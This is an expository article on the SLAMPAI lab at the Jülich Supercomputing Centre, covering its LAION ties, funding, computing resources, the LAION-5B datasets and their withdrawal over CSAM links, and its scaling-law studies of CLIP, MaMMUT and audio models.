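# Jenia Jitsev's Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab at Jülich

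## What the lab is, who works in it and who pays for it

The Scalable Learning and Multi-Purpose AI Lab (SLAMPAI) is a small research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC) in western Germany. It studies how AI models improve with more parameters, data and computing power, and it builds open models and datasets. JSC is part of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a publicly funded research centre that belongs to the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large national research centres.

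Jenia Jitsev leads the lab. He studied computer science and psychology in Bonn and earned his doctorate in Frankfurt, according to his Helmholtz Association profile, *Jenia Jitsev*. He came to Jülich in 2013 to work in neuroscience and medicine and moved to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC) in 2017. He is a co-founder and the scientific lead of LAION, a non-profit that releases open AI datasets and models. The lab does most of its work with LAION.

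### Basic concepts

Nearly all the lab's work concerns foundation models. A developer trains such a model once, on a broad and usually very large body of data, and then uses it for many tasks. This large first training run, called pre-training, is worth the cost because what the model learns carries over, to some degree, to new data and tasks. Researchers call this transfer and often measure it "zero-shot", by testing the model on a task without giving it any training examples from that task.

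CLIP, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, shows how a zero-shot test can work. A CLIP model has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training uses batches of captioned images and adjusts both networks so that the numbers for an image end up close to those for its own caption and far from those for the other captions in the batch. To sort photographs of birds, a user writes one short sentence per species and, for each photograph, picks the sentence with the closest numbers, without first training the model on bird species. OpenCLIP reproduces CLIP outside OpenAI with open code and a family of open models. CLAP applies the same matching to sound and text.

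Two quantities describe how much training a model has had. "Samples seen" is the number of training examples processed, counting repeats. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) uses as a reference a CLIP model with 12.8 billion samples seen. Its dataset had 1.4 billion image-text pairs, so it processed each pair about nine times. "Compute" is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) trained CLAP models of five sizes. The largest needs about 358 billion operations to process one audio clip with its caption, and they count three times that for each clip in training because the model must also learn from it. With 1.02 billion clips seen, the total is about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations.

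A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. Nezhurina and colleagues use this form, which the audio study takes over:

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = A\,(C + B)^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate and $C$ is the compute. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. $B$ accounts for the flat part of the curve at very low compute, where a model does little better than guess. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls between that flat part and $E$, and $A$ sets the height of the curve. To find the four constants, researchers train many models at different scales, keep the best result at each level of compute and fit the curve to those points. They can leave out the runs that used the most compute, then check whether the curve predicted their results.

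In the audio study the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.0574. Where $B$ and $E$ hardly matter, doubling the compute therefore cuts the error by 3.9%, since $2^{-0.0574}$ is about 0.961. The best model scored 53.6% on a benchmark of 30 audio tasks, so one more doubling should cut its error from 46.4% to about 44.6%. On the same curve, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in compute, would still leave two thirds of the error.

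### The stated programme

According to the Helmholtz Association, Jitsev's research aims for open foundation models that are reproducible and easier to scale, with transparent data, training and testing. Openness matters partly because it makes controlled comparisons possible. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that if a company keeps its training data closed, outsiders can hardly tell whether a better score came from a better design, better data or more compute. With open data and code, a researcher can hold two of these fixed and vary the third.

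The lab's description of itself has shifted towards this programme. In 2024 its page on GitHub, where it publishes code, described its subject as large-scale, transferable deep learning. In a copy of the page from June 2026, the lab calls itself a "LAION hub" "studying scalable open foundation models and datasets". Jitsev still uses the older wording on his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where he lists "scalable and transferable learning" first among his interests and also includes learning in the brain.

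The new wording probably marks a smaller change than it seems to. Zero-shot tests still measure transfer, and scaling laws are still a way of studying scale. The real changes are that the lab now treats datasets as a subject in their own right and presents its tie to LAION as part of its identity.

### Members, collaborators and the overlap with LAION

The lab's GitHub page shows no public members. The best list of its staff is on LAION's *Team* page, which places four people in the lab, including Jitsev. Mehdi Cherti, a researcher with a doctorate in computer science, works on open multimodal models (models that handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text), datasets and scaling laws. Marianna Nezhurina is a doctoral student at both JSC and the University of Tübingen whose subjects include datasets, scaling laws and the training of AI agents. Gijs Wijngaard works on audio models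 and open multimodal datasets. Tomer Porian may also belong to the lab, since he gave JSC as an address on the 2025 scaling-law paper.

All four also belong to LAION, where Jitsev is a founder and the scientific lead, Cherti is a founding member, and Nezhurina and Wijngaard are members. They list both JSC and LAION as affiliations on their papers, and sometimes others. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) lists four for Jitsev: JSC, LAION, the Open-Ψ (Open-Sci) Collective, which is an open-science group, and the OpenEuroLLM project.

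This makes it hard to say where the lab's output ends and LAION's begins. The lab's GitHub repositories for two of its main scaling-law papers are copies of LAION repositories, but the OpenEuroLLM team scheduled its experiments with autoexperiment, a program from the lab's account. The Helmholtz Association, in its profile of a Jülich employee, credits more than 100 million downloads to models by Jitsev "and his team at LAION", so that figure doesn't measure the lab's work alone. The acknowledgements show a rough division. Research grants go to people at Jülich and their academic partners, while the datasets carry LAION's name and Hugging Face gives LAION free public storage.

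Most of the lab's regular outside collaborators are outside Jülich but inside LAION:

- Christoph Schuhmann is LAION's organisational lead and a founder.
- Romain Beaumont, another founder, builds open models and tools for large-scale training.
- Ross Wightman signs with a LAION address on the 2026 audio paper.
- Ludwig Schmidt is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and a member of LAION.

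Matthias Bethge and A. Sophia Koepke are the exceptions. Bethge is at the University of Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center, and Koepke has posts there and at the Technical University of Munich. Both share the senior author positions with Jitsev on *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a large video dataset, and Koepke does so again on the audio paper. Nezhurina's doctorate also links the lab to Tübingen.

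Since 2026 Jitsev has also co-directed the North Rhine-Westphalia (NRW) unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, which connects leading AI researchers through local units. Jülich is in NRW. The University of Bonn's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026) lists him among the co-directors, for "Forschungszentrum Jülich & LAION", and ELLIS's *Jenia Jitsev* page lists him as a unit director and member. The unit has eight founding institutions and more than 40 principal investigators. Its agenda is close to the lab's, and the first item on ELLIS's *Unit NRW* page is open-source foundation models with open access to data, models and source code.

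ELLIS dates the unit's founding to 1 April 2026, but the Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *ELLIS Unit NRW Scientific Kick-off* (2026) dates it to May, the month of the public announcement. Joint scientific work started with a meeting in Siegburg on 16 October.

### Grants

Six publicly funded projects recur in the acknowledgements of the lab's recent papers. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a paper on training data for AI agents, Nezhurina and Jitsev thank all six. The money comes from Germany's Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), two European Union programmes and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner states buy and run supercomputers.

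| Project | Funder | Grant number |
|---|---|---|
| WestAI (AI Service Center West) | BMFTR | 01IS22094B |
| OPENHAFM | BMFTR | 01IS24085C |
| MINERVA | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and BMFTR | 101182737 and 16HPC117K |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU, Digital Europe Programme | 101195233 |
| LLMs4EU | EU, Digital Europe Programme | 101198470 |
| ELLIOT | EU, Horizon Programme | 101214398 |

OpenEuroLLM, the project with the clearest public description, aims to develop language models for European languages with fully open data, code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* page lists a budget of €37.4 million and 20 partners, including research institutions, companies and EuroHPC computing centres. The budget covers the whole consortium, so it gives little indication of how much reaches Jülich.

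WestAI, a German AI service centre, has helped fund the lab's research. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a study of training data for reasoning models, lists it as a source of partial funding. Part of WestAI's job is evidently to supply computing power to others, since *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) acknowledges it for doing so.

Five of the six grants were in place by September 2025, when Jitsev and his co-authors acknowledged them in *Open-sci-ref-0.02*, a set of reference language models. The sixth, LLMs4EU, appears in the 2026 papers. Wijngaard and colleagues thank every project except WestAI in their audio paper, which may mean only that WestAI didn't fund that work.

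Partners bring money of their own. Bethge's support for the video dataset, for example, includes philanthropic funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

### Computing time at Jülich and elsewhere

Such grants pay for people and projects, but the lab's experiments also need more computing time than most university groups can get. Nezhurina and colleagues used 1,024 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) to train openMaMMUT-L/14, an open image-text model whose scale they chose with the help of their 2025 scaling laws. The training took 35,300 GPU hours, or about a day and a half if all the chips ran at once. The whole study required many more runs, because fitting a scaling law requires a measurement at every combination of model size and samples seen.

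The lab's host operates three machines relevant to the lab's work. Jitsev and Cherti, both members of the lab, co-wrote *JUWELS Booster* (Kesselheim, Herten and colleagues, 2021), which presented one of these machines, then a new GPU system, to researchers as suited to large-scale AI. The lab still receives its computing time through formal allocations, and the route depends on the machine.

JUWELS Booster went into service in 2020. JSC runs it as a national and European resource for the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the alliance of Germany's three national computing centres, and for AI researchers in the Helmholtz Association. The Gauss Centre grants the lab time on it through the John von Neumann Institute for Computing, which handles allocations at Jülich.

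JURECA is much smaller. Gauss-Allianz's *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)* page lists it as having 768 GPUs and being in service since May 2021. Grants of time on JURECA come from JSC itself and from JARA, the research alliance between Jülich and RWTH Aachen University. JARA has its own allocation committee, which a neuroscience team thanks in *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) for time on the same machine.

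JUPITER, the newest and by far the largest, is Europe's first exascale computer, which means it can perform about a billion billion operations per second. Slides from RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025) describe some 6,000 nodes with four Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips each, and name EuroHPC, the BMFTR and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia as the buyers. The lab's staff started early, working on JEDI, a prototype of the machine, through the JUPITER Research and Early Access Program. They later won computing time on JUPITER through the Gauss AI Competition, which the Gauss Centre and the BMFTR support. They also get time through the Gauss Centre in the same way as for JUWELS Booster.

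For the video dataset, Hochlehnert and colleagues also had computing time and storage on LEONARDO, a supercomputer at the Italian centre CINECA, under a EuroHPC "Extreme Access" grant. The acknowledgements of individuals show more clearly how the lab benefits from being at JSC. Many papers credit JSC staff by name, including Björn Hagemeier for help with storing and handling data.

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre (JSC) retired the JUWELS Cluster on 5 November 2026, as it announced in *Farewell, JUWELS Cluster!* (2026). The Cluster and the JUWELS Booster were separate modules of one system, according to JSC's *JUWELS* page. The Cluster dated from 2018 and ran on Intel processors, while the Booster has the Nvidia GPUs that the lab's training runs depend on.

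## From medical images to open image-text models, 2020 to 2023

### The deep learning team and COVIDNetX

In the early 2020s Jitsev headed a group at JSC called the Cross-Sectional Team Deep Learning. DKFZ, the German Cancer Research Center, hosted a seminar by him and described the team's subject as large-scale transferable deep learning. The lab later described itself in nearly the same words. The name SLAMPAI was in use by March 2023, when Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!*, a Jülich press release, introduced Jitsev and Cherti as experts in the lab.

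The team's COVIDNetX project aimed to diagnose COVID-19 from medical images. Public X-ray collections of COVID-19 patients were small, so the team planned to pre-train a large network on ordinary photographs and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on the medical images. Kesselheim and colleagues reported first results on COVIDx, a public set of lung X-rays from people with COVID-19, people with other pneumonia and healthy people. After pre-training on 1.4 million photographs, the network found 84% of the COVID-19 cases, and 88% of the X-rays it labelled as COVID-19 were labelled correctly. It was still unclear whether much more pre-training would help with such a small, specialised dataset.

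### Pre-training on photographs and chest X-rays

Cherti and Jitsev (2021), in *Effect of Pre-Training Scale*, tested this directly with two ResNets, a standard type of image network, one with 26 million parameters and one with 928 million. They trained each to classify either photographs or chest X-rays. The photographs came from ImageNet-1k (1.4 million images) or ImageNet-21k (14 million). For the X-rays, they pooled four public collections with 873,000 images of 229,000 patients in total, leaving out any collection they were using for testing.

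They then fine-tuned each network on new datasets of both kinds. They used each dataset's whole training set for "full" transfer and between 1 and 500 examples per class for "few-shot" transfer.

Scale helped in every case when networks trained on photographs were transferred to other photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy in full transfer rose from 75.9% with the small network and ImageNet-1k to 88.5% with the large network and ImageNet-21k. With only one or five examples per class, the gain from scale was sometimes 20 to 30 percentage points. When networks trained on X-rays were transferred to other X-rays, scale helped in full transfer but showed no clear benefit in few-shot transfer.

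Going from photographs to X-rays gave the most interesting result. These are the full-transfer scores of the large network:

| X-ray dataset | Images | Pre-trained on pooled X-rays | On ImageNet-1k | On ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| PadChest | 160,000 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| NIH Chest X-ray14 | 112,000 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 82.8 |
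| COVIDx | 16,000 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Tuberculosis | 800 | 90.9 | 81.5 | 80.8 |

The top four rows give the mean AUC across diseases. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the network ranks an image with a disease above one without it. The bottom two rows give accuracy. On the four large datasets, training on 14 million photographs worked about as well as training on the pooled X-rays, or clearly better. Cherti and Jitsev concluded that enough general data can make large medical collections unnecessary.

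That conclusion is too strong for the small datasets, where X-ray pre-training won by 4 to 10 points and moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k barely changed the large network's score. COVIDx, the test case for COVIDNetX, was one of these small datasets. The comparison also used 14 million photographs but fewer than a million X-rays, so it shows that quantity can make up for a poor match, not that the match is unimportant. Cherti and Jitsev also caution that they chose the fine-tuning settings by a rule other researchers had developed on photographs, and that tuning separately for X-rays might have changed the results.

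### LAION and its first datasets

The team needed more data to scale the experiments further but could not get it, because the next larger image collections, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, were proprietary. In his seminar, Jitsev argued for deriving scaling laws for transfer from systematic experiments, which would have to vary the pre-training data as well as the model.

CLIP widened the gap, because OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs and released the models but not the pairs. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) lists two more closed datasets, with 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion pairs. The largest public alternative had 100 million pairs, but its texts often had little to do with the images. The others had about 12 million at most.

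LAION grew out of a wish for an open version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Jitsev recalls in the Jülich press release that he and his colleagues wanted such a model for scientific study and soon found like-minded people online. One was Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher in Hamburg. Others joined from Paris, Bucharest and Cologne, and later from North America. Early on, volunteers ran the collection software on their own computers.

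Their first large dataset was LAION-400M. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they built it:

1. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image link that came with an "alt-text", the description a web page supplies in case the image cannot be shown.
2. They downloaded the images and dropped duplicates, very short texts and very small files.
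3. They ran OpenAI's CLIP on each pair and kept those whose image and text had a similarity of at least 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.
4. They used CLIP again to try to filter out illegal content.

The result was 413 million image-text pairs. LAION published the texts and links to the images, but not the images themselves, so each user had to download them. Jitsev is one of the nine authors, and JSC is one of his listed affiliations. Cherti is not an author.

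LAION repeated the procedure on a larger scale to build LAION-5B. It released the dataset at the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). The CLIP filter reduced about 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English texts. The English part, called LAION-2B, matters most for the lab's later work.

The list of author contributions credits Jitsev with organising the science, planning experiments, securing computing time and storage, supervising, and helping to write the paper, including its discussion of ethics. It credits Cherti with evaluating the CLIP models, debugging the distributed training, running experiments on JUWELS Booster and analysing the results. According to the press release, the two Jülich researchers also brought LAION's volunteer experts onto the Jülich machines.

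Those experiments were meant to show that image-text pairs scraped from the web with little human checking were good enough for training. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (its largest CLIP design) reached 75.6% zero-shot accuracy. The same design reached 72.8% when trained on LAION-400M and 75.2% when trained on LAION-2B. Results were close on most tests, but on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the LAION-400M model trailed OpenAI's by 24 points, and Schuhmann and colleagues had no explanation for the gap.

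LAION-5B soon had users outside Jülich, including the makers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on parts of the dataset. In the press release, Cherti lists analysing and predicting the sun's activity from satellite images among the possible uses of such models.

### The OpenCLIP scaling study

Open data let the group run the systematic experiment Jitsev had called for. For *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained 29 CLIP models, varying the model size, the amount of data and the length of training. Jitsev led the project. Cherti planned and ran experiments, collected the results and checked the training data for test images.

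The training rule is the one OpenAI used. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image $i$ out of all $N$ texts in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for text $i$. The learned number $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates similar candidates. Pure guessing gives a loss of $\log N$, about 10.4 for OpenAI's batches of 32,768 pairs. A larger batch makes the task harder because it contains more wrong answers, so batch size could affect what a model learns.

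Large batches also need a lot of memory. A full table of similarities for 32,768 pairs takes 4 GB on every GPU. The team had each GPU compare only its own 256 pairs with the rest of the batch, which cut this to 64 MB without changing the result.

The grid had three dimensions:

- **Model:** five designs, from ViT-B/32 with 151 million parameters to ViT-g/14 with 1.37 billion.
- **Data:** 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs, all from LAION.
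- **Samples seen:** 3, 13 or 34 billion.

Cherti and colleagues trained the three smaller designs at all nine combinations of data and samples seen. They had the resources for only one run of each of the two largest. They report using up to 1,520 GPUs, although the largest run they list used 1,024. Most of the work ran on JUWELS Booster, and some ran on a machine belonging to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Together the 29 runs took about 1.06 million GPU hours and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity.

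Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, shows how the dimensions interact:

| Model | Samples seen | 80M pairs | 400M pairs | 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 3 billion | 61.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

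Training on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million brought no improvement at 13 billion samples seen, but it did at 34 billion. With only 80 million pairs, ViT-B/32 gained nothing from extending training from 13 billion to 34 billion samples, by which point it had seen each pair about 425 times.

ViT-H/14, trained on 2 billion pairs with 34 billion samples seen, had the best result at 78.0%. OpenAI's best model in the comparison scored 75.5%. The ViT-H/14 run used more than a fifth of all the GPU hours.

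### The power law, worked through

To summarise the runs, Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law to the best model in each range of compute:

$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the total error rate, $\beta$ replaces the $A$ of the group's 2025 formula, and $\alpha$ includes the minus sign. Unlike the 2025 formula, this one has no term for the error that would remain with unlimited compute.

Doubling the compute multiplies the error by $2^{\alpha}$, whatever the starting point. The fit on ImageNet gave $\alpha = -0.11$ for the OpenCLIP models, and $2^{-0.11}$ is about 0.93, so each doubling cuts the error by about 7%. For OpenAI's models $\alpha$ was $-0.16$, a cut of about 10%. At these rates, halving the error would take roughly 550 times the compute on the OpenCLIP curve and about 76 times on OpenAI's.

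The model with 78.0% accuracy had an error of 22.0%. Training it on twice as many samples would double the compute, so its error should fall to about 20.4%, an accuracy of 79.6%. Cherti and colleagues predicted 79.7% using the unrounded fit.

The order reverses on image retrieval, where the model gets a caption and must rank the correct image among its first five choices. On MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, $\alpha$ was $-0.08$ for OpenCLIP and $-0.05$ for OpenAI's CLIP, or cuts of about 5% and 3% per doubling. The pattern was the same on Flickr30K, a second retrieval test, with $-0.19$ for OpenCLIP and $-0.10$ for OpenAI's CLIP.

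These exponents rest on few measurements, especially for OpenAI, where the main fit used only three models. Those models differ in size but share one dataset and training length. Cherti and colleagues could not add more because the data were private, though they found the same pattern when they included OpenAI's older ResNet versions.

### Was it the data?

Cherti and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The model designs were identical and the training recipes nearly so, but the datasets were built differently. OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Such a collection covers many named things evenly, which may suit a classification test. LAION kept pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as good matches,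 and retrieval tests measure how well a model matches images with texts.

A comparison at equal scale supports them better than the exponents do. OpenAI and LAION each trained a ViT-L/14 model on 400 million pairs, with 13 billion samples seen. OpenAI's model scored higher on ImageNet, with 75.5% against 73.1%, while LAION's scored higher on MS-COCO retrieval, with 68.4% against 61.1%.

The main remaining difference was batch size. Many OpenCLIP runs used 86,000 to 88,000 pairs per batch. As a control, the team trained three of the designs on LAION-400M with smaller and larger batches. The larger batches raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is close to noise, since two runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points. Because larger batches did not lower accuracy, they cannot explain why OpenCLIP trailed on ImageNet.

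The paper has no small-batch control for retrieval, where OpenCLIP was ahead, so larger batches could be another explanation for its lead. The earlier LAION-5B results make this unlikely. Two models in those results have the same ImageNet scores as the small-batch controls, 62.9% and 72.8%, and are very probably the same models. They beat OpenAI's models on MS-COCO retrieval by 5.5 and 7.2 points.

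So the data explanation is probably right, but the study doesn't show which property of the data matters. Cherti and colleagues proposed rebuilding the dataset with a different filter and measuring the scaling again, but left this test for later work. In 2025, the group used scaling laws to compare CLIP with another design, MaMMUT. Its members present their 2026 audio models in LAION's *News & releases* as doing for sound what LAION-5B and OpenCLIP did for images.

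### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The most serious objection to this work is that its data included child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel 2023) reported many hundreds of known instances in LAION-5B. Thiel compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with databases of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. The researchers did not view the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

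LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on 19 December. It pointed out that the datasets held only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. LAION (2024) later put Thiel's count at 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the dataset, and complained that it had learned of the report from the press a day before publication.

Thiel objected to the release itself. In remarks quoted by PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), he said a scrape of the whole web "should have been confined to a research operation" and needed far more checking before anyone made it public. His report also recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. LAION replied that openness allows outsiders to find such faults, whereas companies that scrape the same web in private face no such inspection.

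LAION is right about inspection, but its reply doesn't address timing. Child protection organisations already kept lists of hashes, but LAION obtained them only in 2024, after the finding. It now recommends them to everyone who builds such datasets, because filters alone proved unreliable. Mistakes in an open dataset are also hard to undo, since copies spread and no central host controls them. Schuhmann and colleagues had urged people to use the data only for academic purposes, yet companies built products on it.

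LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION had checked its stored hashes against 16.2 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including his 1,008. Many of the other links were probably dead. It also removed links to photographs of children that Human Rights Watch had reported as a privacy risk. The "research" version of the dataset leaves out about 65 million further pairs that a classifier and a keyword filter both flagged as suspicious, and the "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million to remove most pornography. Users must state their affiliation and consent to the terms to get either version.

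The withdrawal hurt the lab, whose case for open data rests on reproducibility. The code and trained models remained useful, but for more than eight months outsiders could not get the dataset behind the lab's main scaling study from LAION, its official source, to repeat the training.

Re-LAION-5B restores most of that ability but does not allow an exact repeat. LAION says it contains 5.5 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion in the original, a larger drop than the filters it describes would cause. Links also stop working, so later users cannot download exactly the images that the team had. The scores should still be close to the originals. When Cherti and colleagues replaced LAION-400M with a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B, ImageNet accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. This evidence is indirect because the cleaning was not random, and a direct test would require training the same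 models again on the cleaned data.

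## Comparing models fairly and testing their reasoning, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who propose a new way to train a model usually compare it with the old way at one or two sizes. This can pick the wrong winner. In an invented example, method X has an error of 50% after one unit of compute and method Y has 60%. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies X's error by 0.8 and Y's by 0.7:

| Compute | Error of X | Error of Y |
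|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| 100 | 32.0% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 | 25.6% | 20.6% |

The curves cross at about 23 units. A team that could only run tests at 10 units would choose X, which does five points worse than the alternative at 1,000 units. Much of the lab's work since 2024 is about avoiding this mistake.

### CLIP against MaMMUT

In their 2025 scaling-law study, Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a design that adds caption writing to CLIP's matching task. MaMMUT's text network processes each caption twice. On one pass it receives the whole caption and produces the numbers for matching, as in CLIP. On the other it predicts each word from the image and the words before it. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

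$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \lambda L_{\text{caption}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Because of the extra pass, MaMMUT needs about 21% more compute than CLIP at the L/14 size for the same number of samples, so a fair comparison has to match the compute.

The team trained both designs on three open datasets of about 1.4 billion image-text pairs each: DataComp-1.4B, DFN-1.4B and Re-LAION-1.4B. Re-LAION-1.4B consists of the cleaned English LAION pairs that the team could still download after about 30% of the links had died. The team used 15 model configurations and 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples seen, but covered a smaller range on DFN-1.4B.

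For each run they also searched for a good batch size and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). This matters most for short runs. With OpenAI's batch size of 32,768 pairs, a run of 1.28 million samples would allow only 39 adjustments, and the model would perform worse than its design allows.

### Why the formula has four constants

The 2022 OpenCLIP study fitted a plain power law, which works over a limited range of compute but fails at both ends. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 99.9% error, and less training can hardly make a model worse than that, but the power law has no upper limit. The best 2022 model had 22% error, and with the fitted exponent of −0.11, the predicted error passes 100% at roughly a millionth of that model's compute. As compute increases, the predicted error falls towards zero, which real models cannot reach because the task and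 the training method both impose limits.

Nezhurina and colleagues therefore required a curve that stays above zero, always falls as compute grows and levels off at a fixed error. Their formula, $A(C + B)^{-\alpha} + E$, meets all three requirements. With no compute, the error is $AB^{-\alpha} + E$, so $B$ provides a finite starting point near chance, while $E$ keeps the curve from falling to zero. Setting $B$ and $E$ to zero gives the plain power law.

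The added realism makes the curve harder to fit. Over a short stretch, a fast decline towards a high floor looks much like a slow decline towards a low one. Telling them apart takes many measurements over a wide range, which is why the team trained so many small models.

### What the comparison found

CLIP did better than MaMMUT at small scales, but MaMMUT did better at large ones. On ImageNet and on MS-COCO retrieval, their curves crossed between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations with all three datasets. Training a CLIP L/14 model on 12.8 billion samples takes about $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 20 to 200 times as many. MaMMUT also did better at large scales on segmentation, where a model labels each part of an image. For that test, the team fine-tuned the models first, and the curves crossed at a smaller scale, about $10^{18}$ operations.

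The curves also predicted the ImageNet accuracy of two models trained with more compute than any run used in the fit:

| Model, 12.8 billion samples | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 79.6% | 78.8–80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 82.0% | 81.5–82.6% | 80.3% |

The CLIP prediction held, but MaMMUT's result fell well below its predicted interval. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because the formula assumes mostly fresh data and the large run went through its 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. But the CLIP model repeated the same data just as often and missed its prediction by only 0.4 points. Either repetition hurts MaMMUT more, or the curve's prediction for MaMMUT was too high. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the fitted constants, not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape at larger scales.

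A second set of predictions in the same paper suggests that those in the table were too optimistic. The team estimated the best number of samples for a given amount of compute, then predicted the error from that number. For the compute of the large MaMMUT run, this gave 79.9% for MaMMUT and 79.5% for CLIP, with overlapping intervals. MaMMUT's measured 80.3% fits this forecast much better. MaMMUT is probably the better design at large scale, since it won in many settings, but its lead looks closer to one point than to the two and a half in the table.

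The dataset results bear on a question left open in 2022, whether training data explained why OpenAI's models did better on classification and LAION's on retrieval. The new measurements show the same split, this time with little repetition of data. DataComp matched OpenAI's closed dataset on classification and matched Re-LAION on retrieval, so one dataset can do well on both.

DFN beat both open rivals on both tasks, but that result deserves more caution than Nezhurina and colleagues give it. They measured DFN only up to about 300 million samples seen. Some of its lead may come from the model used to filter its data, which DFN's makers had fine-tuned on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the sources of the two tests.

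The same method showed that SigLIP, a popular variant of CLIP with a different loss function, scaled no better than CLIP when both had the same training data. Earlier claims that SigLIP was better relied partly on closed data.

The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of compute required. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, so each training length needs its own run. Keeping the rate constant cut compute by 98%, because one run per model gives measurements at every length, and the crossing stayed in the same range. The data is also a limit, since 1.4 billion unique pairs are too few to test predictions at 12.8 billion samples without repetition.

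This was the lab's own project. All four authors from Jülich (Nezhurina, Porian, Cherti and Jitsev) made core contributions, and the other three came from LAION, Pisa and Eindhoven.

### How large should a language model be?

Badly tuned small runs had already misled language-model researchers. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about $6ND$ operations, so a fixed budget of $C$ operations forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the best model size grows as $C^{0.88}$, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that it grows as $C^{0.5}$. With 100 times the compute, the model should be about 58 times larger and trained on less than twice the text under the OpenAI rule, whereas both should grow tenfold under the DeepMind rule.

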